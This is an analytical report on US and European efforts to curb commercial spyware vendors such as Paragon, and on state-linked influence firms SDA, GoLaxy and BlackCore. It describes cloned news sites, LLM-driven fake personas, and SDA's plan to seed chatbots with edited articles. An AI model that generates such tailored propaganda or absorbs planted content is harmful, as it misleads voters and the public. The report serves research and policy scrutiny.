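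In February 2024 the State Department announced that it could refuse visas to people involved in developing or selling commercial spyware, and to their immediate families. The policy built on visa bans that the United States had introduced in 2021, after the murder of Jamal Khashoggi, for people who pursue dissidents abroad on a government's behalf. By late April 2024 the department had used the new policy against 13 people, according to *Mythical Beasts and where to find them*, a study by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

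A visa ban is much milder than an asset freeze, though it is awkward for a founder who wants to meet American investors or officials. The department did not name the 13 people. This makes the measure easy to use, but banks and business partners get no warning, and nobody outside the government can tell whether the 13 changed their behavior.

### Paragon

Paragon is the best test of whether the reward worked. The company, whose founders include former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak, presented itself as the responsible vendor and stressed the ethical and lawful use of its spyware, Graphite. Graphite can break into a phone and read encrypted messages without the phone's owner clicking on anything.

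| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | ICE signs a $2 million contract with Paragon's US subsidiary, without competition |
| October 2024 | The Biden administration stops work on the contract to check whether it complies with the order |
| Late 2024 | Israeli media report that AE Industrial Partners, an American private equity firm, has bought Paragon to merge it with its cybersecurity company REDLattice |
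| Early 2025 | WhatsApp reveals that someone has targeted about 90 of its users with Graphite |
| June 2025 | Paragon says it has ended its contract with Italy's intelligence agencies |
| August 2025 | The Trump administration restarts the ICE contract |
| January 2026 | ICE closes out the contract |

The WhatsApp users were in several countries. The Citizen Lab and Italian prosecutors confirmed that journalists and activists in Italy were among the targets, according to NPR's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026). Paragon told the Israeli newspaper Haaretz that it had offered to help find out whether someone had used Graphite on a journalist, and had ended the contract when the Italian authorities declined.

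The order was meant to encourage vendors to drop customers for reasons like that, but Paragon announced the break only after WhatsApp had exposed the attacks. Selling only to democracies would not have prevented the scandal either. Italy is hardly the kind of government covered by the order's clause on systematic repression, and even a vendor that chooses its customers carefully may not know whom they are watching.

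Cooper Quintin, a technologist at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, argued that Paragon's sale to Americans let ICE get around the order, which he described as a ban on spyware under foreign control. The order's text does not quite support him. Foreign control counts against a vendor only if the controlling party spies on the United States, and a change of owner does not erase a vendor's record of misuse. The sale may have eased worries about Israeli access to American secrets, but it should not have settled concerns about misuse in Italy.

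ICE could have met the test by finding that the Italian targeting was not meant to intimidate anyone or curb dissent, or by accepting Paragon's break with Italy as a sufficient remedy. The contract restarted two months after Paragon announced that break, which fits the second explanation but does not prove it. ICE may also have applied the test improperly. Outsiders cannot tell, because the agency has released so little. The news site 404 Media sued for the contract records and received heavily redacted documents, and ICE had let Paragon ask for redactions, according to the site's article *We Sued ICE to Get Its Spyware Contract*. Two legal groups filed a separate suit in October 2025 for records on Paragon and on Cellebrite, which sells phone-extraction tools, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE to gain access to sophisticated foreign-made spyware*.

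### The order in December 2026

ICE has used spyware since then, but the vendor is not publicly known. On April 1, 2026, Todd Lyons, then its acting director, told members of Congress that he had approved a tool for investigating foreign terrorist organisations and fentanyl traffickers, who increasingly communicate through encrypted platforms. He did not name it. In May, the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, said that ICE had no relationship with Paragon or the company that acquired it, but would not say whether ICE could still access Paragon's tools through a third party. NPR found no contract between ICE and REDLattice on federal procurement websites, but another contractor could have bundled Graphite with other services.

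Lyons also wrote that he had certified the tool's use as compliant with the order. His certification would not have been enough, because the order requires the secretary of homeland security to certify personally. The secretary may also have signed a certificate. In July 2026 Gary Peters (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security Committee, asked ICE for the reports that the order requires and for the documents behind the decisions to halt and restart the Paragon contract. Committee staff had been asking for a briefing since December 2025 without a substantive answer. Peters's letter describes the roughly 90 Graphite targets as journalists and members of civil society, but WhatsApp's count covered all the targeted users it had found, and only some of them were journalists or activists.

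Executive Order 14093 was almost certainly still in force in early December 2026. ICE said in April that it was complying with it, Peters relied on it in July, and no repeal had been reported. The government's attitude has changed more than the order's text. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, told NPR in May that "we're starting to see erosion" of the American campaign against the industry. In August President Trump signed a memorandum creating a programme of private-sector hacking against cross-border cybercrime. According to *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* (Chertoff, 2026), the programme raises new questions for the companies that take part. An administration that wants more private hacking could keep the order and interpret its risk test generously.

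### The Pall Mall Process

One country's purchasing rule does not stop other customers from buying spyware. In March 2023 the United States and several partners signed a joint statement promising to work together against the spread and misuse of commercial spyware, and more countries joined in March 2024. Britain and France started a broader effort, the Pall Mall Process, with a declaration on February 6, 2024. It includes companies and civil society groups as well as governments. The United States, Italy and Greece signed the declaration along with the two hosts. Israel, which has more spyware vendors than any other country, did not sign.

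The Pall Mall Process produced a code of practice for states in 2025, and by March 2026 its members were working on a second code for the industry. The state code explicitly addresses intermediaries, grouping together resellers, distributors, brokers and system integrators. The State Department's 2023 guiding principles on surveillance technology had mentioned only "vendors".

Both the declaration and the state code are voluntary, so a government that breaks its promises faces no penalty beyond embarrassment. *Tackling Spyware Abuse* (Amirfar, 2026) calls for states to work towards a binding, enforceable framework. But the states that would have to write it also buy spyware. Fourteen of the EU's 27 members had bought it from NSO Group alone, and few governments would accept a treaty that let others examine their intelligence services' purchases. A voluntary process can at least keep buyers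 talking, and if enough of them adopted a test like the American one, vendors would risk losing a much larger market.

A government's pledge does not bind its country's companies either. Japan signed the joint statement, but in 2024 the Japanese company Sompo Cyber Security became a partner of Cognyte, an Israeli surveillance vendor.

The Atlantic Council researchers argue for regulating the trade rather than banning it. They think a complete ban would strengthen governments' demands for built-in access to encrypted services, which would put far more people's messages at risk. They also warn that rules on commercial spyware don't cover the tools agencies build themselves, which agencies can use to commit the same abuses. They compare their approach to cannabis in the United States, where many states have replaced prohibition with a legal and closely supervised market. The comparison is imperfect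 because the governments that would supervise the spyware market are also its main customers and want to keep their purchases secret.

### What the Mythical Beasts studies counted

The Atlantic Council has tried to measure the market in a series of studies called Mythical Beasts, because vendors tend to take their names from fantasy and mythology. The 2024 study began with the vendors that Amnesty International, the Citizen Lab, the Carnegie Endowment and news outlets had exposed. Researchers then searched corporate registries and databases for each vendor's subsidiaries, investors, suppliers and other direct connections, and required at least two open sources for every entity.

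The dataset covers 435 entities in 42 countries from 1992 to 2023. Only 49 were vendors. The rest included 179 individuals, 95 investors, 36 subsidiaries and 32 holding companies. Israel accounted for 43.9% of the entities, Italy for 13.6% and India for 7.8%.

The 2025 update raised the total to 561 entities in 46 countries. Graham and colleagues counted 31 American investors, up from 11, which made the United States the largest source of investors in their sample. AE Industrial's purchase of Paragon was one of the new investments. The increase came in 2024, when the US government was already discouraging the trade through the order and Treasury sanctions on Intellexa.

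The size of the American lead is less clear. Graham and colleagues write that the United States had three times as many investors as the next three countries. But The Record's *US investors in spyware firms nearly tripled in 2024* gives the study's figures for the next two countries as 26 in Israel and 12 in Italy, which together exceed the American total. The researchers also counted investors, not dollars, so 20 small stakes would count for more than one purchase of a whole company. Nobody has a reliable figure for the money. The Atlantic Council traced a widely repeated $12 billion estimate of the market's value to a 2019 newspaper article that gave no source.

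American ownership could help enforcement, since American owners must answer to American courts and regulators. Graham and colleagues think it undermines US policy, because some of the American money went to vendors whose products governments had used against journalists and activists. It could do both, and which effect is stronger depends on whether the US government uses its power over the new owners.

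The market had not visibly shrunk by the end of 2024, and all six trends from the first study, including vendors changing their names and moving between countries, continued in the update. But the data is poor evidence on whether any particular control worked. The sample starts from companies that somebody has exposed, so it tends to miss vendors that have stayed hidden. It ends soon after the second round of Intellexa sanctions, too early to catch slow effects. There is also no comparison group, so the market might have grown faster without the controls.

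The most important gap in the evidence on purchasing rules is that the studies do not record use or count government customers. They cannot show whether any agency stopped buying spyware, or whether a vendor dropped a customer to please Washington. British estimates of the number of countries involved do not fill this gap. A 2023 estimate counted more than 80 countries that had bought spyware. In April 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated that about 100 countries had access to spyware and other intrusion tools that could threaten British devices. The two figures are hard to compare because the later one could include countries that built or stole their tools. Neither suggests, though, that fewer governments have the technology.

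### Intermediaries

The 2024 study identified two resellers, and the update found ten in Mexico alone. Those ten had been working since at least 2011, so most of the increase comes from better research. The researchers found them through leaks, an investigation of connected individuals and documents that later Mexican governments released. The resellers sold Pegasus to Mexican agencies under misleading contracts that hid both the product and NSO Group's name.

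For a 2026 brief on intermediaries, Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold held roundtables and interviews in late 2025 with staff of hacking and vulnerability research companies, security researchers and some intermediaries, all of whom are anonymous. The brief separates brokers, who typically buy a single flaw or exploit and sell it on, from resellers, who package a finished product with training and technical support for a new customer. The difference matters for regulation because a broker may be one person with a list of contacts, while a reseller is more likely to be a company that a government can license.

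Intermediaries help governments get around trade rules. Bangladesh bans direct trade with Israel, but in 2018 it acquired Israeli surveillance technology through resellers in Hungary and Thailand. In 2021 it bought from Intellexa's reseller, Passitora, through Toru Group, a Swiss company operating from the British Virgin Islands. The vendor QuaDream set up a reseller, InReach, in 2017 solely to promote its products outside Israel, reportedly to get around the EU's dual-use rules.

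Intermediaries also make spyware more expensive. Participants said that each broker in a chain adds 10% to 15% to the price of an exploit, so three onward sales would raise the price by between a third and a half. The reseller MATIC sold Pegasus to Poland's anti-corruption bureau at a markup of nearly $1.5 million. Roberts and colleagues conclude that smaller states cannot afford the best tools because of these markups. If so, driving out intermediaries would cut off customers that cannot buy directly, such as Bangladesh, but could lower the price for everyone else. The markup figures come from anonymous participants and a few known deals, so they are best read as rough estimates.

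The brief recommends that governments require brokers and resellers to disclose their suppliers, investors, subcontractors and parent companies before bidding for contracts on cyber operations. In the United States, defence logistics rules already require the names of supply chain intermediaries, but not of investors or parent companies. The brief also proposes that Britain and France create voluntary certification for intermediaries that disclose accurately and assess the human rights impact of their sales. Certified firms would get faster licences for low-risk deals and a better chance of winning government contracts. This would extend the American order's reward to intermediaries.

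Paragon's record is a reason for some caution about certification, because a firm can make a good case for its own conduct and still lose track of what its customers do. Disclosure would help honest buyers find out whom they are paying. It would help less in a case like Mexico's, where the agencies that would have checked the disclosures belonged to the government that was buying Pegasus.

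## Social Design Agency and GoLaxy, two firms serving their own governments

The spyware vendors in the earlier cases sold largely to foreign governments, and their home states sometimes had reasons to restrain them. Israel cut its list of permitted buyers, and a Greek court convicted Intellexa's founder. The Social Design Agency (SDA) in Moscow and GoLaxy in Beijing work mainly for their own governments, unlike firms such as BlackCore that sell influence campaigns abroad. No licensing office or judge at home is likely to stop them, so foreign governments have relied mostly on sanctions. SDA is the best test of sanctions so far, because the EU, the United States and Britain have all sanctioned it and leaked files show some of what it did next.

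### Doppelganger and its cloned news sites

Ilya Gambashidze founded SDA in 2002. The Insider (2026), a Russian investigative outlet that obtained hacked correspondence, traces the Doppelganger campaign to the spring of 2022, shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when Gambashidze discussed a propaganda campaign aimed at the West with Sergei Kiriyenko, first deputy chief of staff in Russia's presidential administration. That summer the Kremlin decided to launch one in five European countries. The campaign is best known for copying the websites of Western news outlets and filling the copies with invented stories, hence its name, which means "double".

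SDA planned the stories and their timing while its partner Structura ran the technology, according to DomainTools' *The SDA / Structura / Doppelgänger, Influence Operations, Infrastructure, Reach, and Potential* (2026). After a story appeared on one of the network's sites, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels shared the link. Clusters of new X accounts then pasted it into replies under posts that were already attracting attention. The links redirected readers through intermediate addresses, which hid the destination, sorted readers by country and let the operators replace a lost site. The network also used Meta's advertising system, as CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) documents.

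The campaign took a lot of people. Ulyanova interviewed one former writer, "Sasha", for *The Return of the "Doppelganger"*. He was from MGIMO, the Moscow university that trains Russian diplomats, and joined in 2023 through ANO Dialog, a Kremlin-linked non-profit that also worked on the campaign. He translated or wrote three to five articles a day. Writers earned 100,000 to 120,000 roubles a month, collected in cash at a Moscow coworking space. Managers sent them "content plans", and one of Sasha's matched a point in the leaked minutes of an SDA meeting. Sasha said most of his colleagues did not believe what they wrote and stayed for the money.

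AI supplemented this workforce. *US, Western Sanctions Target Foreign Disinformation* (Faridzadeh) reports that an FBI affidavit alleged the network used AI-generated content alongside fake profiles and paid advertisements. *Putin’s “Doppelgängers”* (Lyndell, 2026) reports that SDA's strategists also used AI to identify each country's most sensitive issues.

The company plans to use AI more in 2026. One project, "AI News", aims to produce hundreds of videos for French audiences. Another is a "self-filling knowledge base" about Germany, a Wikipedia-style site that already held more than 200,000 pages. Baker and Bengani (2026) found in *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* that SDA also wanted to "train" six AI platforms a month with edited articles, apparently so that chatbots would repeat its claims. Nobody has shown that this works. Jacob Rogers of the Wikimedia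 Foundation, which supports Wikipedia, told them that copies of the encyclopedia rarely last because they lack the editors to keep them up to date.

### Sanctions and the domain seizures

| Date | Who acted | Main targets | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | EU | SDA, Structura, three other entities and seven people | Sanctions over the war in Ukraine |
| March 2024 | US Treasury | SDA and Structura | Probably Executive Order 14024 |
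| September 4, 2024 | US Treasury | ANO Dialog, its subsidiary and its director, among others | Executive Order 14024 |
| September 4, 2024 | US Justice Department | 32 web domains | Money laundering and trademark law |
| October 28, 2024 | Britain | SDA, Structura, ANO Dialog and three senior figures | Russia sanctions |
| May 11, 2026 | Britain | 49 people working for SDA | Russia sanctions |
| November 16, 2026 | EU | SDA again, and 24 of its staff | Sanctions against Russian destabilisation |

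Executive Order 14024 let the Treasury block ANO Dialog because the Russian government owned or controlled it, as Willkie's *U.S. government responds to Russia’s interference in the 2024 presidential election* (2024) explains. The Treasury very likely used the same order against SDA six months earlier. A Kremlin contractor is an easy target under this order because officials must show its link to the state but do not have to prove that a post was false or changed anyone's vote.

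The EU's first listing also depended on Russia's conduct, in this case the war. The November 2026 listing placed SDA under a separate regime that covers operations against the EU itself. The measures are asset freezes and travel bans (*EU sanctions target Moscow-linked propaganda agency, hacker group*, The Brussels Times, 2026). *EU sanctions pro-Russia hackers, two dozen staff at Kremlin disinformation contractor* (Martin, 2026) reports that the practical effects are similar, but that the EU could later ban transactions involving servers and network equipment. Britain had already sanctioned 22 of the 24 listed staff.

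The United States seized the domains under ordinary criminal law. Some of the sites imitated The Washington Post and Fox News, which gave prosecutors a trademark case. Trademark law probably did not help against sites with invented names, such as Lex Omnium, which Ulyanova lists among the seized sites. The money laundering claim mattered more for those sites. The affidavit alleged that the network had paid for domains and advertisements in cryptocurrency and so evaded sanctions. The Treasury's listing in March probably strengthened that claim, because an American registrar could no longer lawfully sell SDA a domain.

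### What happened to SDA's output

In May 2024, two months after the American sanctions, EU DisinfoLab (2024), a Brussels research group, judged that researchers and governments had disrupted the operation but not stopped it. After the domain seizures that September, Ulyanova found at least six sites still publishing under their old names, and Lex Omnium, Le Belligerent and Le Vinaigre had moved to addresses ending in .su, the old Soviet suffix. Sasha's managers had done the same while he worked there, keeping a site's name and changing the ending of its address when European agencies blocked it. In November 2024 CeMAS (2024), a German research centre, found Doppelganger content still available on X, although people had reported it to the company and the EU had opened a review of the platform.

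DomainTools reported in May 2026 that the network could still replace lost domains quickly, and estimated that a typical story reached 1.5 to 2.7 million users. That estimate is a weak guide to the Western audience because it comes mostly from the subscriber counts of large pro-Kremlin Telegram channels, several of which publish mainly in Russian.

A further leak showed that SDA's work extended beyond websites. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) describes a report on an operation in September 2025, in which a group left severed pig heads marked "Macron" outside nine mosques and cultural centres in and around Paris. According to the report, six operatives arrived on September 7, scouted the sites the next day, delivered the heads the following night and left France. A court in Serbia later convicted three men. Many of the files name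 no author, so some of the operations may have originated in the presidential administration rather than at SDA. The files are probably genuine, because Baker and Bengani used historical records of internet addresses to confirm that 42 websites shown in the leaked screenshots had existed.

The dates offer little evidence that SDA moved towards vandalism and reference sites in reaction to sanctions on the cloned news sites. A planning document from May 2023, two months before the EU's first listing, already proposed "cognitive strikes" and protests in NATO countries and advised against openly pro-Russian messages. The sanctions may have sped up a change that SDA was already planning, but nobody knows what it would have done without them. NATO StratCom COE's *Counter FIMI The Case for Disrupting Hostile Actors*, a study of ways to disrupt foreign information campaigns, finds that disruption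 can reduce the short-term spread of content and raise its producers' costs. Whether it deters them is uncertain.

Armenia shows how hard it is to enforce sanctions against websites. In April 2026 SDA drew up a plan to launch an Armenian copy of Wikipedia before the June 7 parliamentary election, hosted in Turkey to hide the Russian connection. Baker and Bengani found three sites that fit the description, all created in January. A Delaware company with a Turkish office hosted one of them. American sanctions forbid such a company to serve SDA, but it can comply only if it knows who the customer is, as with the American firm that hosted sites linked to Intellexa. The provider suspended all three sites on June 9, two days after the election. Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan, whom the campaign had attacked, won decisively.

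The clearest signs of trouble inside SDA followed the 2024 leak, not a sanctions listing. Sofia Zakharova, the presidential administration official who handled the firm's funding, demanded to know why Gambashidze had taken notes at closed meetings. A colleague later told her how often he had seen Gambashidze in the office and that SDA was physically disconnecting the webcams and microphones on office laptops.

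### Exposure as evidence for the client

SDA's files show that it used foreign attention as evidence of its success. Laine and Morozova (2024) describe a leaked video, styled as a film trailer, in which Gambashidze wears a hoodie with the words "Russian Ideological Troops" while captions advertise 300 media outlets and 20 think tanks.

Lyndell found a folder of press and social media coverage that SDA had collected for the presidential administration. It included reposts of the false story that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought yachts, along with attempts to debunk it. The report on the pig heads ended with a long list of news articles in three languages. In another file, SDA claimed 10.6 million views for a false story that Pashinyan had bought a villa in France. Someone in a leaked chat noted with satisfaction that he had been forced to deny it.

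*Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (Pamment and Tsurtsumia, 2025), a study of more than 3,000 documents from the earlier leak, concludes that observers had overestimated Doppelganger's impact and that countermeasures had not had the intended effects, because SDA had used them to strengthen its position. On this account, the firm can present a takedown or a sanctions notice to clients as evidence of its influence. Thomas Rid, a scholar of disinformation, made a similar point in the title of his article about the files, *The Lies Russia Tells Itself*.

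SDA's figures deserve the same suspicion. It claimed that a false story about Zelensky buying flats in Dubai got 86 million views, 10 million of them through 19 "project contractors" who shared it. Baker and Bengani attribute the story to Storm-1516, another Russian operation, so SDA may have been reporting the results of someone else's work. Lyndell judges that the Doppelganger team has had more failures than successes.

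Governments should still expose SDA, because web hosts cannot refuse a customer they have never heard of and voters in a targeted country have a right to know who is lying to them. Officials should probably publish evidence of who owns and pays the firm, without repeating its claims about its reach. Russia's presidential administration may also be harder to fool than SDA's reports imply, since its own staff were supervising Gambashidze closely by 2025.

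### GoLaxy's propaganda system

In April 2025 a security researcher sent Vanderbilt University a cache of GoLaxy documents, almost all in Mandarin. Vanderbilt's Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official, and Brett Benson, a political scientist, described them that August in a New York Times essay, which The Salt Lake Tribune republished as *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act*.

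Researchers at the Institute of Computing Technology, part of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, developed GoLaxy. Goldstein and Benson date the company to 2010, but *Outsourcing Influence*, Ohlberg's 2026 study for the German Marshall Fund, found that it was already advertising a system for monitoring public opinion in 2009. Its chairman, Cheng Xueqi, is also the institute's deputy director.

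Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* reports that GoLaxy calls its propaganda system GoPro. According to the documents, the system collects social media posts and uses them to profile each person's values, beliefs and emotional tendencies. A language model then writes messages to suit that profile, and an AI persona delivers them through comments and other interactions, adjusting its tone during the exchange. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* reports that GoLaxy used DeepSeek's openly available reasoning model.

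Each persona posts from one device, with a stable internet address and within a fixed time zone, so that it looks like a real person. Ohlberg points out that this makes coordination harder to detect but takes more effort per account. GoLaxy therefore still has to do the work of keeping accounts alive, which limited the older networks.

### What the files prove

Company documents mix records of work with sales material, and GoLaxy had reasons to exaggerate to its clients. The table lists what the files describe separately from how well the evidence supports it.

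| Subject | What the files describe | How far the evidence goes |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, 2020 security law | Identifying thousands of participants and opinion leaders among 180,000 Twitter accounts, then "correcting" them through fake profiles | The files contain no sample conversations; GoLaxy denies giving technical support |
| Taiwan, 2024 election | Data on political debate, profiles of more than 5,000 accounts and advice to use bot networks | The advice does not prove that anyone followed it; GoLaxy denies giving technical support |
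| United States | Profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other political figures and thought leaders | No American campaign is known; GoLaxy says it does not specially collect data on US officials |
| Autonomous personas | A system that comments, reposts and likes without an operator | Accounts named in the files were at an early stage, and such systems were largely still in testing |

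Some press accounts went further than the essay. Defense One wrote that GoLaxy had launched campaigns against both Hong Kong and Taiwan, and Axios wrote that it had allegedly used personas before the Taiwanese election. On Taiwan, the essay said only that the company gathered data, "most likely" passed it on and recommended tactics. The evidence on Hong Kong is stronger because the files describe completed work. Defense One adds that The New York Times confirmed the efforts with current and former US officials, but Axios could not verify the documents.

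The congressional profiles are the weakest evidence of an influence operation. GoLaxy says its products rely mainly on open-source data, and a lobbying firm might keep similar files on lawmakers. The profiles are still worrying because GoLaxy also sells a system that turns profiles into tailored messages, so it would need little preparation if a client asked for an American campaign.

GoLaxy told the Times that it provides business intelligence, has built neither a bot network nor tools for profiling individuals, and is not under the authority of any government agency. The last claim is only partly convincing. Goldstein and Benson acknowledge that nobody has publicly confirmed formal government control. But GoLaxy had publicly listed security and military bodies among its clients, and it removed references to government work from its website after the leak. One deleted blog post described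 GoLaxy pitching its AI tools to senior police and security officials.

### The Chinese contractor market

Ohlberg argues that GoLaxy is part of a large industry that exists mainly to watch and steer opinion inside China. Party officials can lose their careers over an online scandal. In 2016 a central government directive made government units at every level responsible for responding promptly to "public opinion incidents". Courts, hospitals, universities and tax offices then became regular customers for software that tracks criticism and warns them before it spreads.

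Many vendors compete for this business, and a large share belong to or grew out of official media such as People's Daily and Xinhua. Some also sell tools for managing people who post on the government's behalf. One tool, "Army Dog", lets an administrator assign tasks, distribute talking points and schedule comments. Most such systems still depend on human operators.

The industry has moved onto Western platforms partly because Chinese citizens and emigrants post criticism there. Even officials in small cities with few international connections therefore want suppliers to monitor those platforms and control thousands of fake accounts on them. Language models matter more for this work than for propaganda in Chinese, partly because few staff know foreign languages well.

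But the tools are harder to use abroad, where a contractor's government can't delete posts as it can at home and the contractor has to get its accounts past the platform's detection. GoLaxy's files call Western platforms "uncontrolled overseas environments" and record limited funding and trouble creating Facebook personas. Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told the news site Nextgov/FCW that it remains unclear whether AI increases the impact of influence operations.

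Any measure aimed at one vendor is weaker because there are others. A government office that could no longer use GoLaxy could hire a rival, and GoLaxy's files list partner companies, including one that helps it create virtual personas.

### What a listing can take from them

Any American action against GoLaxy would follow a precedent involving one of its investors. The Pentagon has flagged Sugon, a supercomputer maker that invested in GoLaxy in 2021, as affiliated with China's military. That label serves as a warning and limits business with the Pentagon, but it does not freeze assets. Goldstein and Benson mention no measure against GoLaxy itself or the institute behind it, but either may still be on the Entity List or the SDN List.

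The EU has sanctioned other Chinese contractors, but for hacking. One of them, Integrity Technology Group, provided support that enabled the hacking of more than 65,000 devices in six member states, according to Cybersecurity Help's *EU imposes new sanctions on Chinese and Iranian firms over cyberattacks*. Officials would find it much harder to count the people misled by a GoLaxy persona than to count hacked devices.

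An asset freeze does little harm to SDA, because the Russian state pays it and it can pay its writers in cash in Moscow. A blacklisting would hurt GoLaxy more if it needed American hardware, but its public AI platform runs on Sugon's machines and a Chinese model that anyone can download. Neither firm has foreign lenders like NSO Group's, who marked down its debt within days of the United States blacklisting it. A foreign court also can't easily make either company hand over its records.

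Both firms still need some things from abroad. SDA uses foreign domains, web hosts and advertising accounts, and sanctions give the providers a legal reason to refuse. It also needs people who write well in French or German. Ulyanova found that Europeans living in Russia had registered domains under EU names for the network. A European who does this for a sanctioned firm risks prosecution at home. Operatives who travel also risk prosecution, as the Serbian convictions show.

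This is probably why Britain and the EU have started to name ordinary employees. The UK government's *UK targets hostile and heinous Russian activity with latest sanctions* names 49 people, including writers, translators and video makers, and the EU's list includes caricaturists and a system administrator. A language graduate who took the job to pay the rent may care more about a European visa than SDA cares about a frozen account. No evidence has yet emerged that the listings have made recruitment harder. The listings may also be unfair, since some of these workers had little say over what they wrote.

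Chinese firms that want to do business abroad have more to lose. Beijing TRS Information Technology, a publicly listed company that names China's Ministry of State Security among its customers, works with Huawei to reach foreign markets and serves Chinese companies that expand overseas. A listing could drive away its foreign partners and some investors. Ohlberg also wants Western universities to look more closely at partnerships with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, because its institutes turn their research into companies like GoLaxy. Universities could do that without waiting for a government to prove who ran a particular campaign.

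## BlackCore's campaigns in France, Angola and elsewhere

SDA and GoLaxy mainly serve their home governments. BlackCore, an Israeli influence firm, appears to sell abroad, as the spyware vendors NSO Group and Intellexa did, which makes it the influence firm most like them. Much of the evidence about it comes from Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference. On June 11, 2026, Viginum published a technical report called *Rokh Solis*, its name for the accounts, websites and methods behind a smear campaign in France's municipal elections that March. Viginum keeps that name separate from BlackCore's because it is more confident that the campaign was a single operation than about who ran it.

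### The campaign against three candidates

The campaign used six websites to attack France Unbowed (LFI), a hard-left party, and three of its members of parliament who were running for mayor: Sébastien Delogu in Marseille, François Piquemal in Toulouse and David Guiraud in Roubaix.

| Site | Registered | What it pretended to be |
|---|---|---|
| Renaissance Catholique Nationale | March 25, 2025 | A Catholic nationalist movement |
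| Forsane Alizza | September 14, 2025 | The return of a dissolved radical Islamist group |
| Le Blog de Sophie | February 9, 2026 | The blog of a former colleague of Delogu who accused him of rape |
| L'Alternative 2026 | February 9, 2026 | A voting guide for Muslims |
| Piquemal Zéro | February 11, 2026 | A site raising awkward questions about Piquemal |
| Delogu pour Palestine | February 19, 2026 | A letter from Delogu selling a calendar of photos of himself, some nude, to help Gaza |

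Viginum classed the accusations against the candidates as manifestly inaccurate or misleading. "Sophie" appeared in a video with her back to the camera and her voice altered. Two Facebook pages attacked Guiraud's views on Palestine, but no website was dedicated to him.

The operators used three of the sites to stage a dispute. The L'Alternative 2026 guide listed 108 left-wing candidates, most of them from or backed by LFI, as sympathetic to a programme that included a religious legal system. Forsane Alizza praised the guide, and a TikTok account belonging to the invented Catholic movement warned its followers about it. Viginum thinks the operators wanted the two sides to draw attention to each other and voters to argue about the place of Muslims in France.

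The operators also used the name of a real child protection charity, Enfance et Partage. For a week they copied the charity's posts to their Facebook page, and then they began writing their own. In three of these, they claimed that the justice system was investigating Piquemal for assaulting a minor.

Some of the work took place offline. Someone pasted up leaflets in Marseille with a QR code leading to Le Blog de Sophie, and Viginum traced photographs of them to five places in the city. The French police may be unable to reach an operator in Tel Aviv, but whoever put up the leaflets was in France at the time.

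On the eve of the second round, fake advertisements about Piquemal appeared on the clothing app Vinted and the website of a regional newspaper, according to an article reposted on Spill. One showed a woman in a burka saying she had chosen him. Viginum does not discuss these advertisements in the main text of its report, so someone else may have been responsible for them.

### How far the campaign spread

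The operators bought or created a lot of fake engagement but gained very little from it. About 500 Facebook pages liked the first post by Le Blog de Sophie on the day it appeared, but many of those pages had no followers and described themselves as beauty pages. On X, 403 of the blog's 416 followers had joined on March 4. Four days later only 13 followers were left, probably because X had suspended the rest. Just after midnight on March 6, at least 21 fake accounts posted the same link within about a minute under one of Piquemal's Facebook posts.

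The operators paid a press release service to place an article about L'Alternative 2026 on legitimate sites, including the Associated Press's. Viginum still found only five shares of the guide on social media. The false posts about an investigation into Piquemal got no reactions.

The campaign's largest asset was the TikTok account, with 112,500 followers. It had gained many of them by posting English-language videos about terrorist attacks in Europe under a name that suggested Irish news. In August 2025 it changed its name and switched to French nationalism, so the followers it had gained before then were not necessarily French voters.

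Viginum concluded that the campaign had very low visibility. Its deputy head, Anne-Sophie Dhiver, said that none of the four foreign operations the agency found around the elections was likely to have distorted the information voters received (Pédech, 2026, *Ingérences numériques étrangères*). The agency was judging exposure and did not measure any effect on votes. Piquemal lost in Toulouse, but nothing in Viginum's evidence suggests that the smears decided the result.

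Viginum still classed the campaign as foreign digital interference. Its test requires misleading content, artificial and deliberate mass distribution, a foreign actor and a threat to the nation's fundamental interests. The last condition depends on what the operators tried to do, so a campaign that hardly anyone saw can meet it.

### From the websites to BlackCore

Four of the sites used Cloudflare to hide their real addresses. They also ran on WordPress, a common publishing program that can answer an automatic request called a pingback. When an investigator sends one, the server may reply directly and reveal its address. Viginum used this method to find that Le Blog de Sophie and L'Alternative 2026 shared a server. Pictures on three of the sites carried the same author name, and an operator had apparently uploaded a screenshot of their desktop by mistake.

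The evidence gets weaker as it moves from the websites towards the people behind them.

| Question | Main evidence | Viginum's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do the four newest sites belong together? | Shared server, registration dates and image data | Yes, with high confidence; one operator may have made them all |
| Do the Guiraud pages and the fake charity page belong with them? | The same pictures or fake accounts, or the same Facebook groups joined at the same time | Yes, with high confidence |
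| Was anyone abroad involved? | Hebrew in file names and a TikTok account located in Israel | Yes, at least indirectly |
| Was BlackCore behind it? | Overlapping accounts, similar methods and tools | Probably, but the exact role of each firm is unclear |
| Who ordered it? | None | Unknown |

The French campaign is linked to BlackCore through a campaign in Angola. Viginum found at least 39 fake accounts that had shared the French material in Facebook groups. It then found 48 more with Portuguese-sounding names and AI-generated photos, which promoted Angola's government and its ruling party, the MPLA. Two accounts from the French set had liked posts by the Angolan set. One account named "Carlos Fernandes" had earlier been named "Alex Dupuis", and some accounts posing as Angolans had commented on Angolan government announcements in French. A section of BlackCore's website referred to training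 it had given the Angolan government.

BlackCore's tools also fit the pattern. The server that hosted its proposals to clients also hosted two other domains, whose subdomains led to software for running fake accounts. One program found the main Facebook groups on a given topic. Many of the 39 accounts joined French political discussion groups on the same day in September 2025, two weeks after BlackCore registered its domain. In February they joined groups for Muslims in Marseille and Arabs in Toulouse.

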